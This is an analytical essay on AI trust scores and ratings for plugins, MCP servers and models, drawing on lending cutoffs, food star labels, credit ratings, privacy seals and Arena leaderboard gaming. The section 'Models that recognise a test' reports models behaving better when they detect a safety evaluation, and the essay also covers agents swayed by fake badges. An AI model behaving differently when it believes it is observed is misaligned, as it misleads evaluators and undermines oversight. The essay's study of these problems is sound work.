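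If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the same pattern can appear in a company that bears all its own losses. A busy security team might read the code of plugins that score below 70 and accept the rest without review. Because nobody read their code, plugins that score 71 could then cause more incidents than plugins that score 69 and were accepted after review. The team might wrongly conclude that the score was worthless. It could learn more by reading the code of a random sample of plugins above the cutoff.

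Mortgage software also gave borrowers below the cutoff another chance, because a "refer" result sent them to a person. The trust_gate function instead returns "reject" and the agent moves on to another tool, so nobody may notice if the score was wrong. AgentScore's "warn" verdict at least leaves room for a person to decide.

### Choosing a cutoff by cost

Suppose a plugin has a probability p of causing serious harm. Accepting a harmful plugin costs A, and refusing a harmless one costs R. The expected cost of accepting the plugin is pA, and the expected cost of refusing it is (1 − p)R. Accepting is cheaper when

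(1 − p) / p > A / R

A user should accept the plugin only if the odds that it is harmless are higher than the loss from accepting a harmful plugin divided by the loss from rejecting a harmless one.

In a hypothetical example, a hobbyist who installs a harmful plugin spends a day resetting passwords, while one who refuses a good plugin spends an evening finding a substitute. If a hospital installs a harmful plugin, it could leak patient records.

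| | Hobbyist | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a harmful plugin (A) | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of refusing a harmless plugin (R) | $50 | $2,000 |
| Odds needed to accept | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Highest acceptable chance of harm | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of accepting a plugin with a 2% chance of harm | $10 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost of refusing the same plugin | $49 | $1,960 |

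The hobbyist should accept the plugin with a 2% chance of harm, and the hospital should refuse it. No single cutoff would suit both.

To turn these odds into a cutoff on a trust score, a user needs to know what odds each score represents. Suppose that a score of 60 meant odds of 10 to 1 and that every 5 points doubled the odds, as a fixed number of points does on many credit scores. The hobbyist's cutoff would be 60, while the hospital would need odds 100 times higher, which takes about 6.6 doublings and puts its cutoff at about 93. On this invented scale, trust_gate's default of 60 would be right for the hobbyist but far too low for the hospital. Nobody can do this calculation for a real trust score until the issuer publishes how often artifacts with each score cause harm.

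The cutoff also depends on what the plugin can access. If the hospital blocked the plugin from patient records, the worst loss might fall to $20,000. The hospital would then need odds of only 10 to 1, and a cutoff of 60 would be enough. Restricting access could therefore help as much as finding a plugin that scores 33 points higher.

Users can also have someone review a plugin before they decide. Bubb and Kaufman show mathematically that when a review has a fixed cost, a lender does best with two cutoffs. It rejects the riskiest applicants, investigates those in the middle and accepts the safest without investigation. The same approach works for plugins. Suppose a review costs c, catches a harmful plugin with probability s and never raises a false alarm. The expected cost of reviewing a plugin is then

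c + p(1 − s)A

Reviewing the plugin has a lower expected loss than accepting it unread when p is above c / (sA), and a lower expected loss than refusing it when p is below (R − c) / (R + (1 − s)A).

If a review costs the hospital $500 and catches 80% of harmful plugins, the hospital should review any plugin with a chance of harm between about 0.03% and 0.37%. On the invented scale, 0.37% corresponds to a score of about 84, and 0.03% would correspond to about 102, which is above the maximum of 100. The hospital should therefore refuse any plugin that scores below 84 and review all the others, even those that score 100. The hobbyist might value an afternoon spent reading code at $100, twice the cost of doing without the plugin, and so should never review one.

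These calculations also show how a careful policy could produce a jump like the one in mortgage defaults. Suppose a company reviews plugins that score below a cutoff and accepts the rest without review. If reviews catch 80% of harmful plugins, those accepted just below the cutoff will cause harm only about a fifth as often as those just above it. The company may still be right to skip reviews above the cutoff if they would cost more than the harm they would prevent.

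### How agents respond to ratings and badges

Some agents choose tools without a fixed cutoff. They see a score alongside a name, a description and perhaps a price, and decide how much weight to give each. Most of the evidence on how they do this comes from simulated shopping.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to choose one of eight products, such as staplers or fitness watches. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. The table shows how each change would affect an agent's chance of choosing a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

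| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" badge at least doubled the product's chances of being chosen with two of the models and nearly doubled them with the third. The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it contained no information about quality, but the agents had no way to know that. The effect was also large when the agents read a plain text list, which is closer than a web page to how an agent would read a registry of tools. Telling the agents to ignore position and put price first weakened the effect.

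The agents did not use ratings consistently. In another test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time. A registry can't assume that showing a score will lead an agent to pick the tool with the better one.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested agents in a simulated market where other agents represented restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put fake awards or invented claims of popularity in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool. Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these two models may distinguish a platform's endorsement from a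 seller's boasts. The comparison is only suggestive because the two markets were different.

All the agents in Bansal and colleagues' market accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. An agent with a cutoff of 70 could easily do the same, taking the first tool that scores 71 when one that scores 95 is also available. A program could prevent this by collecting every tool that passes and then comparing them.

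All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. But some recent tests with tools also found odd preferences. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between MCP tools that did the same job. The models saw each tool's name, description and input fields, but not its code. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called "to" or "recipient_id", the models chose the one with "recipient_id" only 1% to 10% of the time. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that agents gave checkable claims in a tool's listing no more weight than empty praise. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second.

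Neither study tested trust scores, but Li and colleagues found that when a request asked for a copy to go to another person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second in the list. An agent might therefore follow an explicit instruction to use only tools with a score of 90 or more, even if it would otherwise give the score little weight. A program that removed the other tools from the list would be safer, since the agent could not choose a tool it never saw.

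### Would many agents make the same mistake?

Suppose 100 companies consider the same malicious server, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it. If they check the server independently, about ten will accept it, and the number will almost never exceed 20. If they all rely on one score with the same cutoff, there is a 10% chance that every company accepts the server and a 90% chance that none does. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but with a shared score, all 100 can be attacked at once. A safe server with an undeserved low score would also lose all 100 customers.

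Companies can end up with the same cutoff without planning to. Keys and colleagues looked at the lending rules of several of the 50 largest lenders to risky borrowers and found that nearly all used a cutoff of 620. Competition can also lead companies to the same cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman describe how Fannie Mae copied Freddie Mac's cutoffs in the 1990s after it began to receive many loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. A company with a low cutoff for plugins might attract the plugins that stricter companies refuse. Default settings have the same effect, since everyone who installs trust_gate and leaves the threshold alone gets 60.

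When agents judge for themselves, differences between models provide some protection. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. But in some categories all the models mostly chose the same few products, and the "Overall Pick" badge pushed all three models in the same direction. A fixed cutoff removes the remaining differences because it accepts or rejects the same items for every model.

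A model update can also change the choices of many agents that run on it at once, even if no product has changed. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row.

A shared score makes mistakes easier to correct. If an issuer discovers that a server is malicious, it can warn every user by lowering one score. AgentScore can also list which of the MCP servers it monitors depend on a compromised package. But a lower score protects only users whose programs check it again. A gate that runs when someone proposes a code change would not recheck a project that nobody is working on, so that project's agents could keep using the malicious server.

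Companies could reduce the risk of all making the same mistake by using different scanners. Using different cutoffs on the same score would help less, because a malicious server with a score of 95 would pass nearly all of them. On ClawHub, three scanners flagged mostly different skills, so companies that each relied on a different scanner would often have made different mistakes. But they would all have accepted the 50 malicious skills that all three scanners missed.

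## How are trust scores gamed?

Gaming a score means raising it without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives in its common form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yu and colleagues see the same danger in AI safety benchmarks that rely on a fixed metric such as a refusal rate.

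Taken literally, the law is too strong, because a company that aims at a score sometimes improves its product along the way. But developers are not the only people with a reason to want a high score. Issuers, reviewers and even buyers can have one too. A cutoff adds to the temptation, since two extra points are worth far more to a plugin with 69 than to one with 85. (Not everyone gives in to it, and mortgage borrowers near the 620 cutoff apparently did not.)

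### Aiming at what the formula counts

Australia and New Zealand introduced the Health Star Rating in 2014. It is a voluntary label that gives packaged food between half a star and five stars, and manufacturers work out their own ratings. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Health Star Rating system Implementation Guide* (2025) sets out the formula for most foods:

final score = points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium − points for fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes, and in some categories for protein and fibre

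A lower final score earns more stars. Good scores on some nutrients can offset bad scores on others, so protein can make up for sugar. Manufacturers count the points per 100 g or 100 mL, so the rating also depends on what they weigh.

Milo is a chocolate malt powder that people stir into milk. According to Consumer NZ's *Health star rating to be removed from Milo powder*, the powder is almost 50% sugar and earns 1.5 stars on its own, but the pack showed 4.5. The rules at the time let Nestlé rate the product "as prepared", and Nestlé based its calculation on a drink made with skim milk. Mixing 20 g of powder into 200 mL of milk dilutes the powder's sugar from almost 50 g per 100 g to about 5 g per 100 mL, and the milk adds protein. Consumer NZ found that most Milo drinkers used standard or full-cream milk rather than skim.

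Nestlé had followed the rules. In 2018 it took the stars off Milo powder while the government reviewed the scheme, though Nestlé's *Milo Health Star Rating* says that ready-to-drink Milo kept its stars. Regulators later closed the loophole, which The George Institute, a health research organisation, welcomed. Manufacturers may now rate a product "as prepared" only if preparing it means adding water or draining off water or brine, so a drinking chocolate made with milk gets the rating of the dry powder.

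The new rule is harder to exploit but not always more accurate. The rating for canned fruit in syrup includes the syrup, even if the label tells people to drain it. Neither Milo's 4.5 stars nor the 1.5 stars for the dry powder described the drink that most people made.

An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a model with a strict safety filter that most customers leave off. A filter can raise a model's rating by a whole grade, as MLCommons's tests of Mistral models showed. A similar remedy would be for the issuer to test whatever customers get by default.

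Few food companies seem to have simply lied about their stars. A five-year review on the scheme's website (Health Star Rating, 2024) reports a 2018 check of 500 Australian products. About 5% showed too many stars and 5% too few, generally by half a star. Companies that were cheating would be unlikely to understate their ratings as often as they overstated them. Some of the errors may have been the checkers' own, because they had to estimate missing information for 62% of the products.

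A simpler way to benefit from a voluntary score is to show it only when it is good. In *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*, Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues (2020) estimated ratings for both labelled and unlabelled foods. More than 35% of products that earned four stars or more displayed their rating, compared with fewer than 15% of those that earned two or less. The labels in a shop could therefore make the food on sale look healthier than it is, even if every label is correct.

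By late 2025, only 39% of the intended products in Australia and 36% in New Zealand carried Health Star Ratings, against a target of 70%, according to Food Processing's *Health Star Ratings set to become regulated in Australia and NZ* (2026). The two countries' food standards agency, FSANZ, now proposes to make the label compulsory on most packaged foods, and its current consultation ends on 23 December 2026 (*P1067 Health Star Rating system*). Developers of MCP servers face no such rule, so a developer whose server gets a D can leave the badge off their website.

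### Buying popularity

Some trust scores rise with popularity, which developers can buy. PointGuard AI weights popularity at 20% and security at 50%, so a server whose popularity component rose from 10 to 90 would gain 16 points in its total score with no change to its code. The developer would have to raise the security component by 32 points to get the same gain.

GitHub stars are public bookmarks for software projects, and sellers offer them in bulk. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) identified about 4.5 million suspected fake stars. Most of them promoted short-lived projects that contained malware, so the buyers were often people a trust score should expose. For ordinary projects, fake stars seemed to attract real ones for less than two months and did more harm than good afterwards. That may discourage developers who want a lasting reputation, but a short boost can be enough for an attacker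 who needs only a few hundred victims.

The reward for looking popular is large. Xiong and Zhang report that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads. Downloads are an unstable signal there, so an issuer would lose little by dropping popularity from a safety score.

### Many entries and one published score

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into scores. The scores measure preference rather than safety, but they offer the best evidence of what happens when developers can choose which results to publish.

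Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants of its models on the Arena leaderboard just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could see the results and publish only the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest of N scores will usually belong to a lucky variant. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average bonus is

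| Variants tested | Average bonus | Bonus if σ is 10.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 16 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 21 |

The last column uses the margin of error from an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 21 points. Two identical models would score at least that far apart by chance about one time in four, but four other models ranked between these two entries. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

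A model that leads another by 21 points wins only about 53% of votes against it, a difference few users would notice. The lead still matters because so many models have nearly the same score.

Arena's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the bonus at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That is believable, because σ falls as votes accumulate. LMArena also objects to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. The objection is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes the simulation inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

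| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Arena's later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private variants | A few large developers test many | Any developer may, if there is capacity | Still allowed, with no fixed number |
| Withdrawn results | Developers can hide bad scores | Only public models get published scores | Developers can still withdraw unreleased models |
| Lucky scores | Picking the best inflates the ranking | The effect is small and fades | Scores stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
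| Retired models | 205 dropped out silently, with 47 officially listed | Promised to mark them | A public list |

LMArena's stronger argument is that private testing helps developers find their best model. If the variants really differ, the winner may deserve its score. But it will be the best at pleasing Arena's voters, and a developer that also wanted a truthful or secure model might have done better with another variant.

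The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Arena was not the one people could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will publish. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps that requirement.

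A plugin developer can game any trust score that varies from run to run, as scores from an AI judge do, by scanning the plugin repeatedly and publishing the best result. Suppose a plugin's scores average 65 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the cutoff is 70. One scan has a 16% chance of reaching 70, while the best of ten scans has an 82% chance.

### Issuers and the people who pay them

Credit rating agencies have the longest record of selling scores to the companies they score. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged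 issuers. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that the bonds had simply become safer.

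Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and more timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps issuers gave more information to an agency they were paying, and S&P had been too harsh before. Only a record of defaults can show whether a higher rating is accurate or just generous, and AI trust scores still have no equivalent record.

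Ratings can still be gamed when users pay for them, if those users also want high ratings. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, with risk judged by credit rating. Some insurers buy "private letter ratings", which only the paying investor sees. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) found that the insurers with most to lose from a stricter capital rule increased their use of these ratings more than others did. Privately rated bonds had a higher default risk than other bonds with the same rating. The difference was equal to about one step on the rating scale overall, and about three steps among bonds rated investment grade. Total holdings of privately rated bonds had reached $478 billion by 2025.

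Like those life insurers, a company that needs a good trust score to satisfy its auditor or insurer might prefer an issuer known for lenient grades, even though the company's own data would be at risk.

Until 2021, the old capital rule also let insurers exploit coarse grades, because it required the same capital for a bond rated AAA as for one rated A−. Insurers could earn more interest by choosing the riskiest bonds within that band. Similarly, a developer whose employer allows any tool rated A may pick the most powerful tool in that band rather than the safest.

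Sellers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies and using the best rating. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reports, from unnamed sources, that the Financial Stability Board is worried about this in the $1.7 trillion private credit market. Shopping helps sellers only when agencies disagree, and issuers of AI trust scores disagree a great deal. The author of an MCP server could collect grades from several issuers and show the best one on the server's website.

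### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

In the 2000s, many websites displayed privacy seals from organisations such as TRUSTe. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman checked sites with seals against results from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for spyware and junk email. Sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites.

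Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, where the people most eager for an offer are those the offerer should least want. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site everyone already trusts. If the certifier checks little, more dubious sites apply and get through.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sites are bad, and that 20% of the bad sites and 10% of the good ones apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts everyone, 20 of the 110 sites with a seal are bad (18%), compared with 80 of the 890 without one (9%). If the certifier instead rejects three quarters of the bad applicants, only 5 of the 95 sites with a seal are bad (5%), compared with about 10% of the rest. The applicants are the same in both cases, so whether sites with a seal are safer or riskier than the rest depends on how well the certifier checks them.

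TRUSTe had little reason to be strict. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier earns a fee for each seal it issues and nothing for a rejection. But fees were not the only factor. BBBOnline, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, between $225 and $5,000 a year, yet Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of its 284 sites as bad. Edelman credits BBBOnline's detailed checks on applicants.

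TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly called sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme would err by trusting sites it shouldn't. It also said that some of the sites Edelman named had left the programme. SiteAdvisor's mistakes could well have inflated the count of untrustworthy sites. They would explain the gap between sealed and unsealed sites only if they were more common among sites with TRUSTe's seal, but BBBOnline's sites did well on the same tests.

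At least one AI registry has a similar business model. Product Hunt's *CraftedTrust* describes a service that scores MCP servers from 0 to 100 for free and sells certification to publishers who want a "verified" badge. Nothing shows that payment affects the scores. But a user comparing two servers that both score 75, one with a paid badge, would need to know what certification required besides payment. If it required very little, Edelman's result suggests the badge may mislead the user.

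Arena, too, now earns money from the companies it ranks. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a paid service that helps AI developers assess their own models with feedback from Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026. Developers pay for evaluations, not for a place in the ranking, but Arena could lose a lot of revenue by angering its largest customers.

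Security firms may have the opposite incentive, to give low scores, because a company that sells protection against dangerous MCP servers benefits when buyers believe that most servers are dangerous. PointGuard AI sells such protection and gave mostly Ds and Fs, though its grades may be sincere.

### Reviewers who don't want to do harm

Scores can drift upwards even when no developer or issuer is dishonest. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied an online marketplace where employers rated the freelancers they hired. Ratings rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. They argue that employers hesitate to give bad marks because those marks hurt the freelancers who get them. As more freelancers get top marks, a four out of five looks worse and does more damage, so employers give more fives.

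This kind of inflation pushes nearly all scores toward the top of the scale. If nearly all skills in a registry have between 4.7 and 5 stars, users have to compare them mostly by differences of 0.1, which a single low rating can erase. Averages from different years also become hard to compare, since a 4.5 from several years ago may have been a better result than a 4.7 today.

The pressure would be strong in a registry where volunteers write free skills and reviewers know them. It has had little chance to build up on ClawHub because so few people leave reviews. Sympathy doesn't affect automatic scanners, but the people who set their thresholds may get complaints only from publishers with low scores.

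### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in one. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests.

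A model's published trust score can be inflated as if someone had cheated, even when nobody intended it. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests, and a model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations.

Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 5% of the dangerous requests it classifies as real and to none of those it classifies as tests. It recognises 80% of test prompts and misclassifies 10% of real requests as tests. Its published failure rate will be 1% (5% of 20%), but its failure rate in use will be 4.5% (5% of 90%). Model B's failure rate is 3% both in tests and in use. A will rank above B, although B is safer in use.

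More test prompts would narrow the margin of error around the 1% figure, but the figure would still be wrong. The gap between test results and real behavior would also tend to grow as models get better at telling tests from real requests, so an index could show safety improving from one year to the next when models had only become better at recognizing tests.

Issuers can make tests look more like ordinary use by taking requests from real conversations, as Arena did for its agent safety ranking. They can also give a model the same requests with and without signs of a test, and compare how often it fails. If the two failure rates differ a lot, the score needs a warning, and the higher rate is the safer one to publish.

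### When aiming at a score is an improvement

Food companies looked for loopholes, but they also made some products healthier. Bablani and colleagues tracked packaged foods in Australia and New Zealand for several years and compared products that adopted the stars with those that did not. In New Zealand, sodium fell by 4.0% and sugar by 2.3% in labelled products relative to the others. In Australia, sodium fell by 1.4%, and the 1.1% fall in sugar was not statistically significant. Foods that started out unhealthy improved more.

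These changes are small, and some companies may have labelled a product because they already planned to improve it. Whatever the manufacturer's motive, people who eat soup with 4% less salt still consume less salt. An uncontrolled comparison would have suggested a much larger effect. The five-year review reports that 79% of 929 labelled products in New Zealand had changed by at least 5% on one key nutrient since 2014, but it notes that the stars might not be the cause.

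Milo and the soup both gained stars because a company paid attention to the formula, but only the soup itself changed. Aiming at a score improves a product when the easiest way to gain points is to fix something that matters to users, when users get the same version that the issuer tested, and when nothing outside the score gets worse as a result. The last condition could fail if, for example, a company replaced sugar with something the formula ignores.

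Removing a password from an MCP server's code earns points and makes the server safer, so an issuer should be glad if every developer aims at that part of the score. A published security policy is less clearly useful, since it helps if someone reads the reports that come in but does nothing if the developer copied the text from another project. For models, training on a wide range of dangerous requests can make refusals more reliable, while training on the test's own prompts mostly teaches the model to pass that test.

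Singh and colleagues tried something close to the second case by training a model on data that was either 0% or 70% from Arena. With the Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live ranking. It is still a good example of a score that doubled while performance on other tasks improved little.

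### Which defences work?

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data and models can't learn the answers in advance. This matters most for fixed lists of prompts. But an issuer can test a closed model only by sending the prompts to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who connect their models to Arena in this way can collect every prompt their models receive. The items are therefore hidden only from the public and other developers, so an issuer needs either fresh items or a binding promise that the developer won't keep them. Keeping items private also doesn't stop a model from recognising the style of a test.

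An issuer could re-test the public version unannounced, at random times, from an ordinary customer's account. This would catch a developer who submits a special version for testing, and it would remove most lucky scores. The plugin that deserved 65 points and got 70 on its best scan would pass a new scan only 16% of the time. If an issuer re-tested a random 10% of artifacts every month, it would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of re-testing any given artifact within a year. A skill can change overnight, so a registry would also have to scan each new version.

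Publishing a score's rules helps companies exploit loopholes, but it also helps outsiders find them. Because the star-rating formula was public, Consumer NZ could show that Milo powder deserved 1.5 stars, not Nestlé's 4.5. If the formula had been secret, critics could only have said that the 4.5 looked wrong. But publishing the full list of patterns a malware scanner searches for would mostly help attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the components, weights and entry rules, and keep the test items and detection patterns private.

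The rules for entering a leaderboard deserve as much attention as the weights in its score. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Given the margin of error in their experiment, a limit of three entries in total would cut the average bonus from about 21 points to 9. Publishing every result would let readers see how many attempts a score took. Arena has not adopted either proposal in full, but Gray Swan already commits to publishing every result for each new release its tracker tests.

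**Separating the issuer from the seller.** An issuer that sells nothing to the companies it grades has less reason to please them. But someone has to pay for the testing, and the private letter ratings show that a buyer's money can also distort ratings. The payer's interest in the result therefore matters more than its identity. A fixed fee that the developer owes even for an F would remove the penalty for strictness that Edelman describes, and assigning issuers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

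It also helps if someone who stands to lose from a bad score can overrule it. Since January 2026, American insurance regulators have been able to contest a credit rating they consider unreasonable, partly by comparing the bond's yield with those of similarly rated bonds. The rating agency does not control those yields. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a record of incidents, which neither the developer nor the score's issuer could improve by choosing what to submit.

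## Would a more detailed label work better?

A detailed label can include information that a total leaves out, but it only helps people who read it, and experience with food labels suggests that many won't. The United States has required a nutrition table on packaged food for over 30 years, yet fewer than half of adults say they use it consistently, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Front-of-package labeling to empower consumers and promote healthy diets* (2025). Most shoppers spend only seconds choosing each item, too little time to work through a table.

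Many countries have therefore added shorter labels to the front of the packet. Some give the whole product one grade, much like a trust score. Some rate sugar, salt and fat separately, like a set of component scores. Others are warnings that appear only when a product has too much of something, a little like a floor rule. Researchers have compared these formats directly, in laboratories and in real shops.

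### Four labels in French supermarkets

In 2016 France had four candidates for an official nutrition label. Nutri-Score gives a food a coloured grade from A to E. SENS puts it in one of four coloured classes, with advice on how often or how much to eat. The other two give separate figures for energy, fat, sugars and salt. Nutri-Couleurs colours each nutrient red, amber or green, and Nutri-Repère uses blue bars to show how much of an adult's daily amount a portion contains.

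*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports a ten-week trial of all four labels in 60 supermarkets. The researchers randomly assigned ten shops to each label and 20 to none. Research assistants stuck 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products, including pizzas, pastries, breads and canned meals. The researchers compared what loyalty-card holders bought in the last six weeks of the trial with what they had bought in the same weeks a year earlier. They subtracted the change in the shops without labels, so that a general trend towards healthier food would not count as an effect of the labels.

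Nutri-Score raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by about 14%. That is only about one extra purchase for every 12 shoppers over six weeks, across the four categories combined (0.021 per shopper in each category). The label had no significant effect on purchases of other products.

The table also shows results from a survey in some of the shops and from an earlier laboratory experiment. The last two columns give the change in the average nutrition score of people's shopping. The score runs from −15 (healthiest) to 40, so a bigger fall is better.

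| Label | Noticed labels on the shelf | Ranked three foods correctly, before and with the label | Change in shops | Change in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (one grade) | 48% | 56%, then 89% | −0.14 | −2.65 |
| SENS (one class) | 46% | 65%, then 79% | −0.06 | −0.81 |
| Nutri-Couleurs (coloured nutrients) | 31% | 61%, then 28% | −0.12 | −1.40 |
| Nutri-Repère (blue bars) | 37% | 61%, then 21% | −0.02 | −1.02 |

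None of the changes in shops was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nutri-Score's improvement of 0.14 points is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Dubois and colleagues describe it as a 2.5% improvement, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at −15.

In the survey, most shoppers ranked three foods correctly before the trial, using the table on the back of the packet. With a nutrient-by-nutrient label on the front, most got the order wrong, and those using Nutri-Repère did barely better than a random guess, which would be right 17% of the time. But the test favoured Nutri-Score, because the "correct" order came from the British scoring system that Nutri-Score adapts. Someone who worried mainly about salt might sensibly have chosen another order.

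Labels that helped people rank foods also didn't reliably improve what they bought. SENS helped with ranking but had no clear effect on purchases. Nutri-Couleurs apparently confused people, yet it came second to Nutri-Score on purchases. Purchases did not differ significantly between the two summary labels and the two detailed ones. Nutri-Score's success may therefore owe more to its letters, its traffic-light colours or its display of the whole range from A to E than to being a summary, but the effects of these features can't be separated in this trial.

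In the laboratory experiment, people chose food from a catalogue of 290 products, then chose again with labels on every product. They had to buy some of what they picked. On average, the effects were 17 times as large as in the supermarkets. The participants knew that researchers were watching, and they had seen the same catalogue without labels a few minutes earlier. In the supermarkets, manufacturers could refuse the labels, and people shopped for weeks, long enough to return to old habits. Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both settings, so the laboratory experiment was a fair guide to which labels worked best, although it greatly overstated their effects.

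Two other findings matter for AI registries. Shoppers did not avoid products without a label, so a developer who hides a bad grade may lose few users. Nutri-Score had its largest effect on fresh prepared foods, where products differed most in quality. Four categories are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because people have no reason to switch when nearly every product has the same grade.

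### Grades, separate nutrients and warnings

*Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021) combined 134 studies in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two labels never tested side by side by using their results against a third. Nutri-Score helped people rank foods by overall healthiness better than traffic-light labels did, including those that rate each nutrient separately, with 1.57 times the odds of a correct answer. Traffic lights worked better than warnings for judging a food's sugar or saturated fat. People found traffic lights informative but confusing.

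For purchases, the best format depended on the goal. Warnings did more than traffic lights to discourage people from buying unhealthy products, and Nutri-Score did more than warnings to encourage them to buy healthy ones. Song and colleagues also compared traffic lights that gave one overall colour with traffic lights that gave a colour for each nutrient, and found no difference in behaviour. This was their closest comparison of one score with several in otherwise similar designs.

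These results call for caution because 95% of the review's studies took place in laboratories. Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile. Warnings more than tripled the odds of a healthy choice compared with no label, and Nutri-Score did better than warnings, yet Nutri-Score is not on the list of labels that significantly increased healthy choices.

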